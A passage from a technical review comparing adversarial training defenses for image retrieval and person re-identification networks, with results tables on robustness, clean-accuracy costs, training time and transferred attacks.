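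One network was trained without guides, using SMA, and another with four pushing guides and one pulling guide per image, using FNA. Both used the classification loss. The table gives mAP on Market-1501, then on Duke, under white-box attacks at 5/255 with Euclidean distance. The single-guide attack is Bai and colleagues' iterative attack.

| Training | Clean | Single-guide attack | SMA | FNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
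| Undefended | 76.0 / 64.9 | 3.2 / 3.7 | 2.3 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 0.3 |
| Metric-preserving | 70.1 / 60.8 | 2.6 / 1.3 | 1.7 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| GOAT without guides | 68.1 / 59.4 | 21.7 / 19.7 | 25.9 / 23.6 | 11.8 / 8.2 |
| GOAT with guides | 70.0 / 57.1 | 26.3 / 24.9 | 29.5 / 28.6 | 16.8 / 14.1 |

On Market-1501, GOAT with guides had almost the same clean mAP as metric-preserving training and kept far more of it under attack. Guides improved robustness on both datasets but lowered clean mAP on Duke by 2.3 points.

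GOAT without guides uses nearly the same training attack as EST. With 32 steps, EST lowered R@1 on CUB by 45 points, whereas GOAT without guides lowered mAP on Market-1501 by only eight. The smaller budget and different dataset could explain some of the difference. The training loss probably matters too, because cross-entropy always moves a shifted embedding back toward its own class and so avoids EST's misleading gradients.

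### Preparing for unfamiliar attacks

A network that resists the attack it was trained on may fail against another. In *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers*, Yang, Weng and colleagues (2022) trained against a perturbation that is the same for every image, combined with a color change that imitates a different camera. Their meta-learning defense, MetaDefense, makes a trial update to the network using real photographs, then computes the updated network's loss on computer-generated pedestrians. The actual update reduces both this loss and the loss on the real photographs.

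The type of training attack greatly affected robustness. On Market-1501, a network trained only against color changes had an mAP of 19.1 under the fixed perturbation, while one trained against both had 46.7. The second network's clean mAP was 75.5, down from 78.2. Yang and colleagues seem to have computed their test attacks on a normally trained network, so these results have the same weakness as those for metric-preserving training and are not comparable with white-box results.

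### The Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues also use meta-learning, but they start from problems in the training data. The number of images per person varies widely because some people pass the cameras more often than others. Many images are also neighboring frames of the same video and add little information. The researchers expect a network trained on such data to recognize some people much better than others.

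They therefore train a diffusion model, a network that generates images, to produce new images of a given person. If a person has fewer images than a set threshold, the model generates enough to reach it. Market-1501 averages about 17 training images per person, so with a threshold of 17, someone with five images would get 12 more. If too large a share of a person's images comes from one camera, the model also generates images in the style of the other cameras.

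The second phase is adversarial training. Each batch contains four images of each of 16 people. FNA attacks them with eight steps and a budget of 5/255, and the method then rescales every perturbation by a random factor. This is part of what the researchers call farthest negative extension softening. If $\hat x$ is the attacked version of image $x$, the network trains on

$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+1.5\,(1-\omega)(\hat x-x),$$

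with $\omega$ drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.8. The factor 1.5 suggests a stronger attack, but the whole multiplier lies between 0.3 and 1.05. More than nine times out of ten it shrinks the perturbation. The average limit per pixel is about 3.4/255, well below the 8/255 and 10/255 used in the tests. The researchers argue that the varied sizes make the training examples less alike.

The method also changes the classifier's target by assigning a little probability to the farthest person, toward whom FNA pulled the image. With $\omega$ at 0.5, the target probability is 0.92 for the correct person and about 0.005 for the farthest. Clean images have a target of 0.90 for the correct person, so despite its name, the softening gives attacked images slightly firmer labels than clean ones. This change is so small that the varied perturbations probably matter more, though no published experiment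 tests the two separately.

Two further components are meant to produce the two invariances in the defense's name. For invariance to attacks, a discriminator network learns to distinguish the embeddings of attacked images from those of clean ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The loss term for this goal has a weight of only 0.001 in the encoder's loss.

Self-meta learning is meant to help with people outside the training set. It splits each batch three to one and uses the smaller part to simulate new data. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the losses on the larger and smaller parts, each including clean and attacked images. The method takes a trial gradient step on $L_1$ with step size $\alpha$, measures $L_2$ at the new weights, and then updates the original weights $\theta$ to reduce

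$$L_1(\theta)+L_2\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_1(\theta)\big)\;\approx\;L_1(\theta)+L_2(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla L_1(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_2(\theta).$$

The approximation holds for small steps. Its last term lowers the loss when the two gradients point in similar directions, so it favors weights where learning from one part of the batch also helps with the other. The simulation is limited because both parts come from the same training identities and cameras.

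### White-box results

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues tested the defense on ResNet-50 and on APNet, a re-identification network with attention layers. They compared it with GOAT and DAS. DAS, the dynamic attack strategy from *Towards Robust Person Re-Identification by Adversarial Training With Dynamic Attack Strategy* (Wei, Pan and colleagues, 2024), varies the budget of the training attack. All attacks perturb the queries and take 16 steps. In the tables, each attack column gives mAP at 8/255, then at 10/255. The first table gives results on Market-1501.

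| Network and defense | Clean mAP / R@1 | FNA | SMA | Single-guide attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 78.5 / 92.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 1.3 / 1.1 |
| ResNet-50, GOAT | 69.7 / 88.2 | 8.6 / 4.4 | 22.9 / 15.2 | 18.0 / 11.7 |
| ResNet-50, DAS | 69.8 / 88.4 | 12.7 / 7.3 | 32.1 / 24.4 | 22.3 / 15.9 |
| ResNet-50, Dual-Invariant | 68.5 / 88.2 | 32.0 / 24.8 | 50.1 / 46.0 | 37.6 / 31.2 |
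| APNet, undefended | 78.5 / 92.1 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 0.7 | 2.3 / 2.1 |
| APNet, GOAT | 70.4 / 88.9 | 9.7 / 5.4 | 21.3 / 15.4 | 18.4 / 12.8 |
| APNet, DAS | 71.9 / 89.0 | 14.1 / 8.2 | 30.9 / 24.4 | 22.2 / 15.0 |
| APNet, Dual-Invariant | 73.3 / 90.2 | 37.4 / 29.7 | 59.1 / 55.1 | 44.4 / 37.9 |

The second table shows Duke.

| Network and defense | Clean mAP / R@1 | FNA | SMA | Single-guide attack |
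|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 68.8 / 83.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 0.8 |
| ResNet-50, GOAT | 57.3 / 75.3 | 7.5 / 3.9 | 18.5 / 13.3 | 16.6 / 12.1 |
| ResNet-50, DAS | 59.0 / 77.3 | 11.2 / 5.9 | 26.1 / 19.4 | 19.4 / 13.7 |
| ResNet-50, Dual-Invariant | 55.3 / 75.8 | 26.0 / 20.8 | 40.7 / 37.5 | 31.2 / 26.9 |
| APNet, undefended | 67.8 / 84.3 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 1.2 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.7 |
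| APNet, GOAT | 59.2 / 78.0 | 7.8 / 4.2 | 18.4 / 12.8 | 14.4 / 10.2 |
| APNet, DAS | 60.6 / 78.2 | 13.0 / 7.3 | 26.5 / 20.3 | 18.8 / 13.1 |
| APNet, Dual-Invariant | 60.4 / 79.0 | 29.6 / 23.1 | 46.4 / 43.6 | 37.0 / 31.9 |

The Dual-Invariant defense at least doubles DAS's mAP under FNA in every case, with similar clean accuracy. With ResNet-50 on Market-1501, its R@1 under FNA at 8/255 is 55.2, compared with 24.9 for DAS.

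Other baselines offered almost no protection. Metric-preserving training gave an mAP of 0.3 under the same attack, consistent with the retest by Bouniot and colleagues. Reducing the images' color depth and smoothing them, without any adversarial training, gave 1.3.

### What the new components add

Most of the large lead over GOAT and DAS does not come from the new components. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues also trained a baseline without them, called Metric AT. It uses adversarial training with FNA, much like GOAT with guides. The table shows results for ResNet-50 with each component added alone to this baseline, then with all four together. Each dataset column gives clean mAP, then mAP under FNA at 8/255 and 10/255.

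| Training | Market-1501 | Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Metric AT | 67.2 / 28.4 / 22.0 | 54.5 / 23.8 / 17.4 |
| With generated images | 67.0 / 29.9 / 22.8 | 55.2 / 24.8 / 18.7 |
| With the discriminator | 67.8 / 30.3 / 23.2 | 54.6 / 25.4 / 19.7 |
| With self-meta learning | 68.2 / 29.5 / 22.2 | 54.9 / 25.1 / 19.5 |
| With farthest-negative softening | 68.3 / 31.0 / 24.6 | 54.8 / 25.2 / 19.8 |
| All components | 68.5 / 32.0 / 24.8 | 55.3 / 26.0 / 20.8 |

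On Market-1501 at 8/255, the full defense leads DAS by 19.3 points, but Metric AT already leads it by 15.7. The four components add the other 3.6 points, and 2.3 on Duke. The researchers took the GOAT and DAS figures from the paper by Wei and colleagues, so the training settings may differ, and perhaps the attack details. A direct comparison would require retraining GOAT and DAS in the newer set-up.

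Another of their baselines, trained on ordinary PGD attacks against the classifier, also suggests that the set-up matters a great deal. Such training should suit re-identification poorly, but the baseline still reached an mAP of 26.2 under FNA on Market-1501, more than twice the figure for DAS. Attacking distances during training instead gained only 2.2 points under FNA, though it gained 9.1 under SMA.

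Batch size had more effect than the new components. Metric AT's mAP under FNA was 30.7 with batches of 32 images, 28.4 with 64 and 23.1 with 256. The full defense scored 2.3 to 3.6 points higher at every size, so the components seem to help. The evidence for individual components is weaker. Many of the differences are around one point, and the researchers report the best of three runs without giving the spread. On Duke, each component added alone slightly lowered mAP under SMA at 8/255, and all four together raised it by only 0.3 points.

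Generating images was meant to make the network perform more evenly across people. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues report that mAP varies less between people than with Metric AT, but the variation is still large, with a standard deviation of 22.7 points around an average of 67.6.

### New people, new cameras and other datasets

All the results above are for people outside the training set, so robustness carries over to new identities, but the cameras are the same as in training. To test new cameras as well, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on one dataset and tested it on the other. They also trained and tested it on CUHK03, a smaller dataset, and MSMT17, a larger one. Each cell gives clean mAP, then mAP under FNA at 8/255.

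| Training and test data | Undefended | Metric AT | Dual-Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501, tested on Duke | 15.1 / 0.2 | 16.5 / 4.5 | 19.1 / 6.2 |
| Duke, tested on Market-1501 | 25.2 / 0.3 | 19.5 / 6.3 | 21.9 / 7.9 |
| CUHK03 | 43.0 / 0.1 | 19.6 / 4.4 | 24.0 / 6.1 |
| MSMT17 | 48.1 / 0.1 | 18.8 / 8.7 | 23.4 / 10.6 |

mAP under attack falls below 8 on a dataset the network was not trained on. Much of this drop comes from the change in cameras, since even undefended networks perform poorly with new ones. But robustness also weakens relative to clean accuracy. On Duke, a network trained there keeps 47 percent of its clean mAP under FNA, while one trained on Market-1501 keeps 32 percent. On Market-1501, the share falls from 47 percent for a network trained there to 36 percent for one trained on Duke.

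The defended networks lose far more clean accuracy on CUHK03 and MSMT17 than on the two main benchmarks. With the Dual-Invariant defense, clean mAP drops by 44 percent on CUHK03 and 51 percent on MSMT17, compared with 13 percent on Market-1501 and 20 percent on Duke. APNet loses less, 21 percent on CUHK03 and 35 percent on MSMT17, but its mAP under FNA is also below 10 on both. The results on Market-1501 and Duke are therefore weak evidence of how well a defended system would work elsewhere.

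### How well the attacks fit the defenses

A defense can appear strong because the attack used to test it ignores how the defense works, as happened with metric-preserving training. This is less likely with GOAT and the Dual-Invariant defense, because both produce an ordinary encoder and do not use the discriminator or classifier during the search. An attacker can compute the encoder's gradients directly, so PGD is a suitable attack for both.

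The range of attacks is narrow, though. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues train the Dual-Invariant defense against FNA and test it against FNA, SMA and the single-guide attack. They present the results for the last two as evidence that the defense generalizes to new types of attack, but in the white-box results above, both are weaker than FNA against every defended network. They report no runs with more steps or random restarts, which Kira and colleagues used to check their place-recognition results.

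None of the tests target the first result alone. FNA pulls a query toward the farthest person, which suits an attacker who wants to push every correct match down the list. An attacker who wants to replace only the top result may just need to move the query toward the nearest wrong person, as greedy top-1 misranking does. The anti-collapse defense gave almost no protection against that attack on CUB, and none of the work discussed here tests the attack on a defended re-identification network.

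The later tests also perturb only the query. But someone who alters surveillance footage to avoid a match changes gallery images, and only Bai and colleagues, among these researchers, attacked gallery images.

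## What robustness costs in clean retrieval accuracy and training time

Adversarial training makes product search less accurate on queries that nobody has attacked, which are the great majority. On SOP, an undefended ResNet-18 ranks a correct product first for 63% of unmodified queries, compared with 48% after adversarial training with hardness manipulation. Training also requires more computation, because each update takes many passes through the network instead of one.

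### The defenses side by side

Zhou and Patel compared EST, ACT and hardness manipulation (HM) on three datasets, using a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table lists clean R@1, then ERS. It also includes the figures for CA-TRIDE from *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, which reports them only at 16 steps. HM uses the LGA target here, and ICS is the extra loss term for structure within a class.

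| Defense | Triplets | PGD steps | CUB | CARS196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 53.9 / 3.8 | 62.5 / 3.6 | 62.9 / 4.0 |
| EST | Random | 8 | 37.1 / 7.9 | 57.1 / 4.4 | 52.7 / 19.0 |
| ACT | Random | 8 | 30.6 / 31.3 | 46.8 / 39.8 | 45.3 / 49.5 |
| HM | Softhard | 8 | 38.0 / 32.4 | 63.2 / 42.4 | 49.0 / 61.7 |
| HM with ICS | Softhard | 8 | 37.2 / 33.5 | 61.7 / 47.9 | 48.3 / 61.2 |
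| CA-TRIDE | Semihard | 16 | 34.9 / 38.6 | 60.7 / 47.7 | 48.3 / 62.4 |
| EST | Random | 32 | 8.5 / 5.3 | 30.7 / 7.3 | 46.0 / 31.7 |
| ACT | Random | 32 | 27.5 / 33.9 | 43.4 / 38.6 | 47.5 / 50.8 |
| HM | Softhard | 32 | 36.5 / 35.9 | 62.3 / 44.9 | 47.7 / 61.8 |
| HM with ICS | Softhard | 32 | 34.9 / 36.0 | 60.2 / 46.0 | 46.8 / 61.6 |

At 32 steps on CUB, ACT loses 26.4 points of R@1 and hardness manipulation loses 17.4. Both lose about 15 points on SOP, but hardness manipulation seems to lose only 0.2 points on CARS196.

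### How much of the saving comes from the sampler

The undefended models and ACT used Random triplets for training, while hardness manipulation used Softhard ones. CUB is the only dataset for which Zhou and Patel published enough runs to separate the sampler's effect from the defense's. The table below gives clean R@1 at 16 PGD steps, with hardness targets from Semihard triplets.

| Training on CUB | Random | Softhard | Gain from Softhard |
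|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.9 | 55.7 | 1.8 |
| ACT | 28.6 | 40.5 | 11.9 |
| Hardness manipulation | 23.8 | 37.4 | 13.6 |

Softhard sampling adds very little to clean retrieval accuracy when training includes no attack, but 12 to 14 points when it does. Hardness manipulation loses more accuracy than ACT with either sampler. Compared with an undefended model trained with the same sampler, hardness manipulation loses 30.1 points with Random triplets and 18.3 with Softhard ones, while ACT loses 25.3 and 15.2. Hardness manipulation appears to lose less in the first table only because ACT's rows there use Random triplets.

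Zhou and Patel attribute the gain to the many difficult Softhard triplets that the attack leaves unperturbed. This can't be the whole reason, since ACT gains almost as much without a cutoff that exempts difficult triplets.

Hardness manipulation still retains more clean accuracy than ACT when their robustness is nearly equal. At 16 steps, ACT with Random triplets has an ERS of 34.7 and hardness manipulation with Softhard triplets has 34.8, but hardness manipulation's R@1 is 8.8 points higher. ACT with Softhard triplets has a higher R@1 than either, but its ERS is only 23.7. The Softhard sampler preserves accuracy, and hardness manipulation reduces the robustness lost by using it.

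### Why the cost seems to vanish on CARS196

With eight steps, the defended CARS196 model even scores higher than the undefended one, 63.2 to 62.5. The dataset is part of the reason. With Random triplets and eight steps, ACT loses 15.7 points on CARS196 and 23.3 on CUB, while EST loses 5.4 and 16.8 respectively. Perhaps car models differ more in overall shape, which a small perturbation cannot erase, while bird species often differ in small markings, but no experiment here tests this explanation.

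The triplet sampler probably accounts for most of the remaining gap in R@1. On CUB at eight steps, Softhard sampling raised ACT's R@1 by 12.2 points. A similar gain on CARS196 would raise ACT from 46.8 to about 59, close to the undefended score.

The undefended model might also improve with Softhard triplets, which would mean that robustness comes with a loss of clean accuracy that the table doesn't show. Another problem is that the undefended model was probably trained at a much lower learning rate, because its results, like ACT's 32-step results, seem to come from the 2021 paper. An undefended model can exceed an R@1 of 62.5 on this dataset, since Panum and colleagues reached 74.0 with a ResNet-50.

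Other measures already show a small loss. The share of queries with a correct image among the first two results falls from 74.0 percent for the undefended model to 72.5 percent for hardness manipulation at 32 steps. Normalized mutual information, which measures how well clusters of embeddings match the true classes on a scale from 0 to 100, falls from 57.0 to 52.7.

The mAP figures suggest that the defense greatly improves the ranking, but they are probably not comparable. Zhou and Patel list an mAP of 23.8 for the undefended model and 35.3 for the defended one. On CUB, too, the rows that seem to come from the 2021 paper have a low mAP for their R@1. With Softhard triplets, moving from 16 to 32 steps lowers ACT's R@1 by 1.1 points and its mAP by 6.2, but only the 32-step row appears to come from the 2021 paper. The two papers may have cut the ranked list at different lengths. Tian and colleagues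 list an undefended CARS196 model with an R@1 of 63.2 and an mAP of 36.6. Compared with that model, hardness manipulation lowers mAP by 1.3 points.

### What a matched baseline would require

A fair measurement of how adversarial training affects clean retrieval accuracy and training time requires an undefended model with the same network, sampler, learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and rule for choosing the final weights. Zhou and Patel published such a run with Softhard triplets for CUB, but not for CARS196 or SOP. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show whether differences of one or two points exceed the variation between seeds.

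The missing runs would be easy to do. Zhou and Patel have released their code with training commands for all three datasets, and an undefended run takes about 3 percent as much computation as a 32-step adversarial run.

In place recognition, Kira and colleagues also did a clean fine-tuning run, which serves as a control. Compared with that run, adversarial training lowered clean R@1 by between 1.6 and 19.3 points on the four test sets.

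A matched baseline can also understate the accuracy lost by adopting a defense. CA-TRIDE trains on semi-hard triplets and has an R@1 of 34.9 on CUB, 9.1 points below the 44.0 of Zhou and Patel's undefended Semihard model. This comparison isolates the effect of the attack, although the two runs differ in length. But a shop without a defense would have no reason to choose the weaker sampler. The shop gives up 20.8 points if it uses CA-TRIDE instead of Softhard, the best undefended model.

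### Whether unseen classes raise the cost

Adversarial training could reduce clean accuracy more for a retrieval model than for a classifier, because a retrieval model has to handle classes it never trained on. The training loss favors only features that separate the training classes and survive the attack. If a perturbation can erase a faint wing pattern, the network may learn to ignore it, even though the pattern might be the best way to recognize a species in the test set. The loss also doesn't favor a more robust feature if that feature is the same in every training species.

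If this were the main cause, the loss in clean accuracy should shrink as the number of training classes grows, because training on more classes encourages a model to learn a wider range of features. CUB has 100 training classes, CARS196 has 98 and SOP has 11,318. At 32 steps, ACT loses 49 percent of its clean R@1 on CUB, 31 percent on CARS196 and 24 percent on SOP.

The difference between CUB and SOP fits the prediction, but the other comparisons fit it less well. CARS196 has about as few classes as CUB but loses much less accuracy. SOP has over 100 times as many classes and still loses a quarter of its correct top results. With hardness manipulation, the losses on CUB and SOP are closer, at 32 and 24 percent. SOP also has far fewer images per class than CUB and gets ten times as many updates, so the difference between them could have another cause. A shortage of training classes probably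 explains some of the loss on CUB, but it can't explain most of the loss on SOP.

Place recognition allows a more controlled comparison because the same network was tested on four sets of unfamiliar places. ARAFT lowered SuperVLAD's clean accuracy by 1.6 points on Pitts30k but by 21 on SPED. The loss was small when only the places were unfamiliar, and larger when changes in season and lighting also made the images look different from the training data.

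A direct test would be to hold out some images of the training classes and compare the clean loss on those images with the loss on unseen classes. Neither Zhou and Patel nor Tian and colleagues report this test.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a more general reason for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A classifier can score each class by the inner product of the image's features with a learned vector, or by the Euclidean distance to a class center. Wang argues that a given change in the features usually alters the inner product by a larger proportion than the distance. That would help the classifier separate similar classes but also help an attacker. Switching four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to a distance-based rule raised their accuracy under attack by 1.6 to 5.6 points and lowered their clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

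This result does not apply directly to the retrieval models above because they already rank by distance. For embeddings of length one, this gives the same order as ranking by inner product. Wang notes a similar equivalence for classifiers that normalize their features. The idea could still hold for the encoder, since a network that is less sensitive to small changes in pixels may also be less sensitive to small real differences between two birds. Wang's experiments used known classes from CIFAR and ImageNet and did not test this.

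### Counting the passes

An update with $\eta$ PGD steps takes $\eta+1$ forward-backward passes. For batches of 112 images and 150 epochs, the totals are roughly as follows.

| PGD steps | Passes per update | Total on CUB | Total on SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7,900 | 80,000 |
| 8 | 9 | 71,000 | 718,000 |
| 16 | 17 | 134,000 | 1.36 million |
| 32 | 33 | 259,000 | 2.63 million |

Going from eight to 32 steps multiplies training time by 3.7. For hardness manipulation without ICS, this raised ERS by 3.5 points on CUB, 2.5 on CARS196 and 0.1 on SOP, and lowered clean R@1 by 0.9 to 1.5 points. With ICS, ERS on CARS196 fell from 47.9 to 46.0. Zhou and Patel suspect that the network overfits to the particular perturbations it trains on. Eight steps look like the better choice, and there is hardly any reason to use more on SOP.

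This count treats all passes as equal, but they can involve different numbers of images. Hardness manipulation attacks all three images of a triplet, ACT attacks two, and CA-TRIDE attacks an average of 1.5. Adding three images for the weight update gives these totals per triplet:

- hardness manipulation with eight steps: 8 × 3 + 3 = 27
- CA-TRIDE with 16 steps: 16 × 1.5 + 3 = 27
- ACT with 32 steps: 32 × 2 + 3 = 67
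- hardness manipulation with 32 steps: 32 × 3 + 3 = 99

By this count, CA-TRIDE is most comparable to hardness manipulation with eight steps, although Tian and colleagues compare it with the 32-step version. With ICS, the eight-step model has a higher R@1 than CA-TRIDE on CUB (37.2 vs. 34.9) but a lower ERS (33.5 vs. 38.6). On CARS196, it scores slightly higher on both measures. On SOP, the two have the same R@1, and CA-TRIDE's ERS is 1.2 points higher.

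Training times differ much less than these counts suggest. Tian and colleagues timed five runs of each method on CUB with one RTX 3090 graphics card. CA-TRIDE averaged 470 minutes and hardness manipulation 550, a saving of 15 percent. Halving the steps should have saved almost half the time, even if the code processed all three images at every step. Work outside the attack, such as choosing triplets and computing collapseness, may have taken much of the time.

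Weaker attacks reduce the cost further. Panum and colleagues took a single gradient step, so each update needed two passes. Kira and colleagues took five steps but attacked only the 20 queries in each batch of 80 images. The attack adds 100 image passes and the loss on the altered queries another 20, so an update processes 200 images instead of 80, or 2.5 times as many. (This leaves out forward passes that need no gradients.)

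Zhou and Patel also mention Free Adversarial Training, a method for classifiers that reuses the gradients from each weight update to build the perturbations. They did not try it with hardness manipulation, and they expect combining it with direct min-max training to cause collapse.

### A learned projection on top of a frozen network

Paket and Baytaş (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, avoid repeated attacks altogether. Their method has three stages.

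1. Fine-tune a pretrained network on clean images with a cross-entropy loss, then freeze it.
2. Attack the frozen network once and save the altered images.
3. Train a small network that maps the frozen embeddings into a new space, where altered images should lie near clean images of their own class.

Let $f$ be the frozen network, $g$ the projection and $a'$ the saved, altered version of the anchor. One version of the third stage uses the triplet loss

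$$L\big(g(f(a')),\;g(f(p)),\;g(f(n))\big),$$

with a clean positive and a clean negative. Paket and Baytaş also use contrastive and angular losses. Only $g$ changes during this stage, and the embeddings that it takes as input stay fixed.

Clean fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 takes an estimated 58 minutes, based on timing one epoch and multiplying by 100. The attack adds 12.7 minutes and the projection 2.7, for a total of 73.4. By the same method, 100 epochs of adversarial training would take an estimated 1,300 minutes, nearly 18 times as long. Someone who already has a suitable clean network would need only the 15.4 minutes for the attack and projection.

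Paket and Baytaş report better robustness on CUB, CARS196 and SOP with clean performance preserved. The clean result is plausible because the original network remains intact and the projection can keep most of the information in its embeddings. The robustness claim needs stronger evidence, because the projection is trained on attacks computed once against the frozen network, and an attacker with full access could run PGD through both. Metric-preserving training for re-identification also used a fixed set of attacked images, and its apparent robustness disappeared when Bouniot and colleagues attacked the defended network itself.

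Freezing the network also limits what any projection can achieve. If an attack makes a sparrow's embedding equal to a gull's, $g$ receives the same input for both and must give the same output. The targeted mismatch attack comes fairly close to this on the undefended CUB model, with an average similarity of 0.883. Freezing just four blocks removed almost all robustness from Kira and colleagues' encoder, so a projection over a fully frozen network is unlikely to withstand a white-box attack. It might do better against an attacker who knows the original network but not the projection. Paket and Baytaş leave tests under other attack configurations to future work.

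## How well the defenses resist transferred attacks compared with white-box attacks

A seller who wants to promote a product usually can't obtain the shop's network, so he computes his perturbation on a surrogate network and hopes it transfers. White-box results show how badly a defended network could do if its parameters leaked, but not whether the defense is worth its loss of clean accuracy while the parameters stay private. Very few experiments provide the numbers needed to decide that.

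### When a defense pays for itself

The decision depends on four accuracies. Let $C_u$ and $C_d$ be the clean accuracy of the undefended and the defended network, and $T_u$ and $T_d$ their accuracy under the same transferred attack, with the same surrogate and perturbation budget. The defense costs $C_u-C_d$ on every clean query and gains $T_d-T_u$ on every attacked one. If the gain is positive, the two balance when the share of attacked queries is

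$$p^*=\frac{C_u-C_d}{(C_u-C_d)+(T_d-T_u)}.$$

In a hypothetical example, an undefended model has an R@1 of 60 on clean queries and 40 under a transferred attack, while a defended one has 45 and 43. The defense lowers R@1 by 15 points on clean queries and raises it by 3 on attacked ones, so it improves average R@1 only if more than 15/18, or 83 percent, of all queries are attacked. If the same two models score 0 and 30 under a white-box attack, a paper that reported only white-box results would show a gain of 30 points and a break-even share of 33 percent.

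The formula weights all queries equally. If a wrong answer to an attacked query did ten times as much harm as one to a clean query, the break-even share in the first example would fall from 83 to 33 percent. A tenfold difference may be realistic for a camera operator looking for a suspect, but less so for a shop.

Clean accuracy alone sets a minimum for the break-even share. A defense helps most when an attack reduces the undefended model's accuracy to zero and leaves the defended model's unchanged. The formula then becomes $1-C_d/C_u$, the relative loss of clean accuracy. With 32 PGD steps on CUB, this minimum is 32 percent for hardness manipulation and 49 percent for ACT. On SOP, it is at least 24 percent for both. A shop that expects attacks on 1 percent of queries would therefore lose accuracy overall with either defense, however well perturbations transfer.

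### Transferred attacks on undefended networks

In 2020, Zhou and colleagues tested how attacks transfer between three undefended networks trained on handwritten digits: LeNet (a small, old design), a network with two convolutional layers, and a ResNet-18. The table gives the average percentile to which CA+ raised a random candidate from a starting point of 50. The diagonal results are white-box, and their values match a budget of 0.3.

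| Surrogate | LeNet as target | Two-layer network as target | ResNet-18 as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 16.6 | 35.1 | 34.3 |
| Two-layer network | 28.6 | 2.1 | 31.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 24.4 | 27.0 | 2.2 |

When transferred between different networks, the attack achieved roughly a third to a half of the intended rise in rank. ResNet-18 was the most effective surrogate. CA−, which is meant to move a candidate from the top of the list to the bottom, transferred much worse. It moved candidates only from percentile 2.1 to 9.3 when transferred from the two-layer network to ResNet-18, compared with 93.9 when it attacked the two-layer network directly.

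A white-box CA+ attack with the same budget left candidates at percentile 30.7 on the EST version of the two-layer network. Transferred attacks left them at 27.0 or 35.1 on the undefended version, depending on the surrogate. Keeping the parameters secret therefore protected the undefended network about as well as EST protected a network whose parameters were known. Zhou and colleagues also transferred perturbations to the defended network and report that the effect was "significantly mitigated", but they give no figure.

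Perturbations transfer more strongly between re-identification networks. Wang and colleagues trained a generator to produce perturbations against AlignedReID, a re-identification model that compares body parts as well as whole images. They then tested the generator on other undefended models, other datasets, or both. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one. All figures in the table are R@1.

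| Target and its dataset | What differs from the surrogate | Clean | White-box | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCB, Market-1501 | model | 88.6 | 5.0 | 31.7 |
| HACNN, Market-1501 | model | 90.6 | 0.9 | 14.8 |
| LSRO, Market-1501 | model | 89.9 | 0.9 | 17.0 |
| AlignedReID, Market-1501 | dataset (CUHK03) | 91.8 | 1.4 | 34.3 |
| AlignedReID, CUHK03 | dataset (Market-1501) | 61.5 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
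| HACNN, CUHK03 | both | 48.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| LSRO, Duke | both | 72.0 | 0.7 | 19.4 |

An attacker without access to the target's architecture or training data still removed most of the correct top results, so these networks need some protection even if their parameters never leak. R@1 was between 4 and 33 points higher than under white-box attacks.

Bai and colleagues attacked the gallery with a budget of 5/255, and their results show how much the attacker's preparation matters. The target was a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy on Market-1501, which had a clean mAP of 77.5.

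| Attack on the ResNet-50 | mAP |
|---|---|
| White-box, iterative | 0.4 |
| White-box, iterative with momentum | 0.8 |
| From a DenseNet-121, single step | 32.8 |
| From a DenseNet-121, iterative | 24.7 |
| From a DenseNet-121, iterative with momentum | 22.3 |
| From three other networks at once, iterative | 14.6 |
| From three other networks at once, iterative with momentum | 14.9 |

The iterative attack is essentially PGD. The momentum version adds each new gradient to a running total and steps in the direction of that total, which smooths out sudden changes of direction. It was slightly weaker as a white-box attack but stronger when transferred from a single network. A perturbation can fit its surrogate too closely to transfer well, so the best white-box attack may not be the best one to transfer.

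Attacking several surrogates together also improves transfer. The attacker averages the distance losses of all the networks, so the perturbation has to work on each of them and depends less on the quirks of any one. Using three surrogates instead of one lowered the target's mAP by another 7 to 10 points. A transfer test with a single surrogate and plain PGD therefore makes any target look safer than it is.

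### Metric-preserving training under transferred attacks

Bai and colleagues ran the only experiment here that gives all four accuracies. Their defense, metric-preserving training, retrains a network on a fixed set of attacked images. They tested four networks on attacked copies of the Market-1501 gallery, using the iterative attack at 5/255. Each cell gives the mAP of the undefended target, then of the defended one. "Triplet" marks a ResNet-50 trained with the triplet loss; the other three networks were trained with cross-entropy.

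| Gallery attacked through | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-50 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50, triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not attacked | 77.5 / 76.7 | 78.2 / 76.7 | 79.1 / 77.3 | 67.9 / 59.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4 / 74.1 | 25.1 / 70.5 | 29.4 / 72.5 | 24.1 / 53.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 26.9 / 72.6 | 0.5 / 76.2 | 36.0 / 72.8 | 32.9 / 52.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.7 / 70.5 | 28.9 / 68.7 | 0.5 / 76.9 | 29.3 / 51.0 |
| ResNet-50, triplet | 38.7 / 72.7 | 47.1 / 72.1 | 48.9 / 73.4 | 0.2 / 57.5 |

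Off the diagonal, transferred attacks lowered mAP by 30 to 53 points for the undefended networks and by only 4 to 9 for the defended ones. The diagonal results are white-box for the undefended networks but probably not for the defended ones, because the attacked galleries seem to come from the original networks. If so, every attack on a defended network in this table is transferred, and every surrogate is undefended.

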